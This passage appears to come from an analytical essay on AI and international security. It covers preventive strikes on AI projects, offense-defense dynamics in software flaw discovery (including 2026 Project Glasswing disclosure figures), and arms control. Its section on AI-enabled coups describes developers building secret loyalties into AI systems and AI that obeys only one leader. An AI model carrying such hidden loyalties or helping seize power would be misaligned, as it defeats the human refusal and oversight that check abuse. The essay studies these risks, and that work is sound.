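Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race despite the threat of attack or sabotage, but they expect the threat to make it spend more on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. Other states would also learn more about its intentions if it refused to negotiate after several warnings.

Better defences could make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and would have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear war. Over time, more efficient methods could also make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving rivals with fewer targets.

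Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. But they don't rule out war, because the United States risked one in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous because of the island's chip factories.

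A rival's fear also depends on what leaders say. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official could reasonably take such statements as a warning, whatever the speakers intended.

However, a state that is sure it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons has little reason to start a war over a rival's data centre. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

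### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make those projects harder to destroy by dispersing and hiding equipment, keeping spare capacity and improving defences. Each country would also try to stay close to its rival in AI and watch the rival's progress carefully. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the American AI industry resilient in order to discourage attacks on it. They draw inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

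These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single step gives one country control of the others. By Powell's reasoning, gradual change removes the motive for a preventive war, and resilience makes war even less attractive. But if one project could overtake every rival in a few months, resilience would protect the project those rivals had most reason to stop.

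Hiding equipment would also make it harder for rivals to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. The promises Mazarr proposes are also subject to the commitment problem. He accepts that trust is too low for promises to solve the problem alone and treats them as a base for other measures.

### Whether a military project is a likelier target

Rivals would probably worry more about a military project than a company's project of the same size, because they would expect the armed forces to field the results sooner, causing a larger and faster shift in power. Secrecy would also make it harder to show that the project was harmless. Katzke and Futerman expect a state superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. That would help inspectors check an agreement, but also help an attacker choose a target.

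Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a new Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible and open to attack. They want rivals to be able to tell such projects from data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", so that rivals don't attack the commercial ones by mistake. An attack on a commercial data centre could cut off service to hospitals, banks and foreign customers, which would bring more countries into the dispute.

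Civilian ownership doesn't guarantee safety from attack. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because officials believed it was making an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence later looked weak, and the factory had supplied a large share of the country's medicines. Biotechnology companies could face the same danger, since equipment for making vaccines can look much like equipment for making weapons.

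AI companies also do a lot of military work. A rival that saw an American company approaching superintelligence would have to consider that the Pentagon might take control of the system. If the company was clearly ahead of all government laboratories, attacking those laboratories would achieve little.

The form of attack is also likely to depend on whether a company or the military is in the lead. Companies employ people from many countries and connect their systems to the internet, so a rival can steal from them or sabotage them quietly. A well-guarded military project would be harder to get into, which might leave a frightened rival with only the more dangerous option of bombing it.

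## What changes when nearly everyone gets access at once

A frightened rival can bomb or sabotage a handful of AI projects, but it can't take back a technology that millions of people already have. Broad access therefore weakens the motive for a preventive attack. It also arms criminals and terrorists, while giving everyone else better means of defence. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the technology and on how quickly defenders can use it.

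### Easy bombs and safe first strikes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and international cooperation become far stronger. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

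One kind of black ball makes mass destruction easy. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

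Wider access raises the chance that someone with the means to destroy a city would do so. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If 50 people have the means, the chance that they include such a person is about 1 in 20,000. If 100 million people do, about 100 of them would destroy a city.

The outcome also depends on how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

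Another kind of black ball leaves destruction difficult but gives powerful states a strong reason to cause it. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Leaders with ordinary motives might then have attacked because they feared the other side was about to.

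If a technology makes destruction easy, broad access makes it more dangerous because more people who might want to cause destruction can use it. Early military access makes a first strike more tempting. For example, a state that secretly learned to track its rivals' submarines would already have the weapons to attack them. Broad access would not remove that temptation, because if several nuclear powers learned to track submarines in the same year, each would have to worry about a first strike from any of the others.

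In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on stronger government as the remedy. Bostrom's examples can't settle the matter because they describe what could have happened and don't show how often such technologies appear.

### When more effort helps the defender

Broad access also gives defenders the technology. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later in several kinds of conflict.

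For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, where the Maginot Line did not reach. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and neither can find more than N. Each flaw that the attacker finds has a (N − D)/N chance of being one that the defender missed, so:

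Flaws only the attacker knows = A × (N − D)/N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

An AI tool that raised the number of flaws each side could find from 10 to 50 would help attackers, and a better tool that raised it from 50 to 90 would help defenders. In practice, nobody knows how many flaws a large program has, so it is hard to tell which stage the world has reached.

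In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and programmers add no new flaws. If AI tools led both sides to the same flaws, the defender would do better than in the table. If programmers added flaws faster than defenders could find them, the defender might never catch up.

The pattern doesn't hold for every weapon. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor for each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. On average, two missiles get through when 10 are fired, and 20 get through when 100 are fired. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path to it, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a defender might eventually be able to fill the air around a target with them. Until then, widespread access to cheap drones would probably favour attackers.

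### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security in 2026 is a good test of these ideas, because AI made both attackers and defenders much better at finding flaws. By 18 November, the public catalogue of software flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries that year (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026).

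The researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in those eight months, well under 1% of the total. The monthly rate was about two-thirds higher than in 2025, when attackers exploited 127 flaws in the whole year. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws that AI had found.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use Mythos Preview before the public could. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April, partners searched for flaws in important software, including their own. Anthropic itself reported flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, to its maintainers. The table uses Anthropic's own counts of those reports. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the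 November figures come from the later version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a fix tripled, even though the share with a fix doubled. Some of the reports are mistaken and will never need a fix.

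AI models are finding possible software flaws faster than people can check them. By November Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said its limited capacity for human checking was holding it back. It had begun sending some reports to maintainers unchecked.

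Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks Glasswing has done badly. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws since then. He could credit Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws catalogued in 2026, about 0.5% of the total, and attackers had exploited two of those 442.

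Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that Garrity's count of fixes is too low. Anthropic's figure of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the bug report. Neither figure includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made quietly in their own software, and those fixes could be the project's main benefit. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Outsiders can't tell how many of those flaws the partners have fixed.

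Garrity has better evidence about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Curl may be unusual, and outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be valid. But that figure counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix as valid.

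AI can also write fixes, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. The researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

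### Whether the head start helped defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but the defender must also fix it. Suppose each side finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender fixes 12% of those it finds, the rate in Anthropic's November figures. The attacker would then have about 80 usable flaws instead of the nine the formula predicts.

Defenders should benefit when both sides find the same flaws, but if they are slow to fix a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may soon find it too. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while reports waited, and between September and November the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. On 16 November, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that in 2027 it would cut the time before it discloses a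 serious flaw from 90 days to 30, which puts pressure on maintainers without giving them more staff. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

The defenders' head start over open-weight models lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 came out in mid-September. On 8 September Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, and the true number was probably several hundred. These fixes are a real gain for open-source software, but they are few compared with the thousands of flaws Anthropic had found.

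The tiny number of exploited flaws could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as Garrity infers, or that the programme succeeded. Attackers can't exploit a flaw after everyone has installed the fix, so a successful programme would also produce a low number.

Google's researchers attribute the rise in attacks mainly to flaws that software makers had already fixed. Attackers seem to be using AI to compare a program's old and new versions and work out what the fix changed. They can then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers how this affects organisations that are slow to update. A shortage of skilled hackers used to limit the number of attacks, and AI could remove that limit. Large software companies have therefore probably gained the most from early access, while a small hospital with old computers may be worse off than before.

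Unlike a software company, an intelligence agency with early access may want to keep a flaw secret and use it. The NSA reportedly exploited one flaw in Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April, before many users had installed the fix, an anonymous group published the NSA's hacking tool, giving everyone access at once. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

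### Power inside a country

A military with exclusive access to advanced AI could also threaten its own citizens. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, such refusals would matter less.

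Davidson and colleagues see three main ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to much better AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it before others could respond. An army that secretly got transformative AI first would most resemble the third case, but it would also be vulnerable to the other two.

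The argument depends on AI that can replace people in most of the jobs a coup requires, and no army has that yet. But some relevant rules already exist. In June 2026, President Trump barred companies from disabling military AI systems without the government's approval, which removes one way to stop officials who misuse those systems.

Wider access might help prevent a coup. If legislators, courts and opposition parties had models as good as the army's, they could look for hidden loyalties in government systems and spot preparations for one. Rival companies could do the same. But wider access also helps people who want to do harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report, listed on Anthropic's *Security* page, describes eight months of attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes. Anthropic can close a user's account, but nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Giving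 everyone the strongest models to prevent a coup seems reckless, particularly for biology.

The two sides' positions are partly compatible, because a check on the army does not require access for everyone. In the earlier example, one person in a million would destroy a city if given access. Giving access to 50 more institutions with a thousand staff each would add about a 5% chance that at least one staff member would be such a person, though vetting could lower it. Giving access to 100 million people would make including such a person almost certain. So a group small enough to supervise could provide most of the political benefit.

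Such a check would be weak if the government could switch it off. In June the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers, and a president trying to seize power could cut off a court or a newspaper in the same way. Institutions would be safer with their own copies, despite the greater risk of theft. But even with an equally capable model, they would be less powerful than the government because they would have far fewer chips and no weapons.

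Bostrom's remedy for easy destruction would make this problem worse. He thinks only extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance of everyone, could protect the world from a weapon that anyone can make. Whoever ran such a system would have an excellent tool for keeping power.

### Bargaining and inspection

An arms control agreement is easier to negotiate when fewer parties have the technology. Two states have one relationship to manage, nine have 36, and 50 have 1,225. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their long-range missiles in 1972 on their own. After India's nuclear test in 1974, it took only seven exporting countries to agree on common rules for selling nuclear technology. If dozens of companies and states can build a dangerous AI system, any one of them that refuses to join an agreement can undo the others' restraint.

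Military secrecy makes an agreement harder to check. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah, to see whether anything the size of a banned missile came out. Model weights can leave a building on a small drive, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips inside were doing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states often reject inspections because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack. An army that used the same data centre for war plans and permitted research would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

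Companies are easier to observe because they want customers. Anyone can test a commercial model, and companies announce their largest data centres to investors. But they can keep their best models private, and inspectors would struggle to tell a harmless business from a military project that rents the same computers.

Control is still possible when many actors hold a technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and its inspectors visit ordinary commercial chemical plants. Most armies had decided they could do without chemical weapons, which probably helped, but they are much less likely to decide that about AI. Timing also matters more for AI, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. A later agreement could still restrict the chips needed to train a stronger model.
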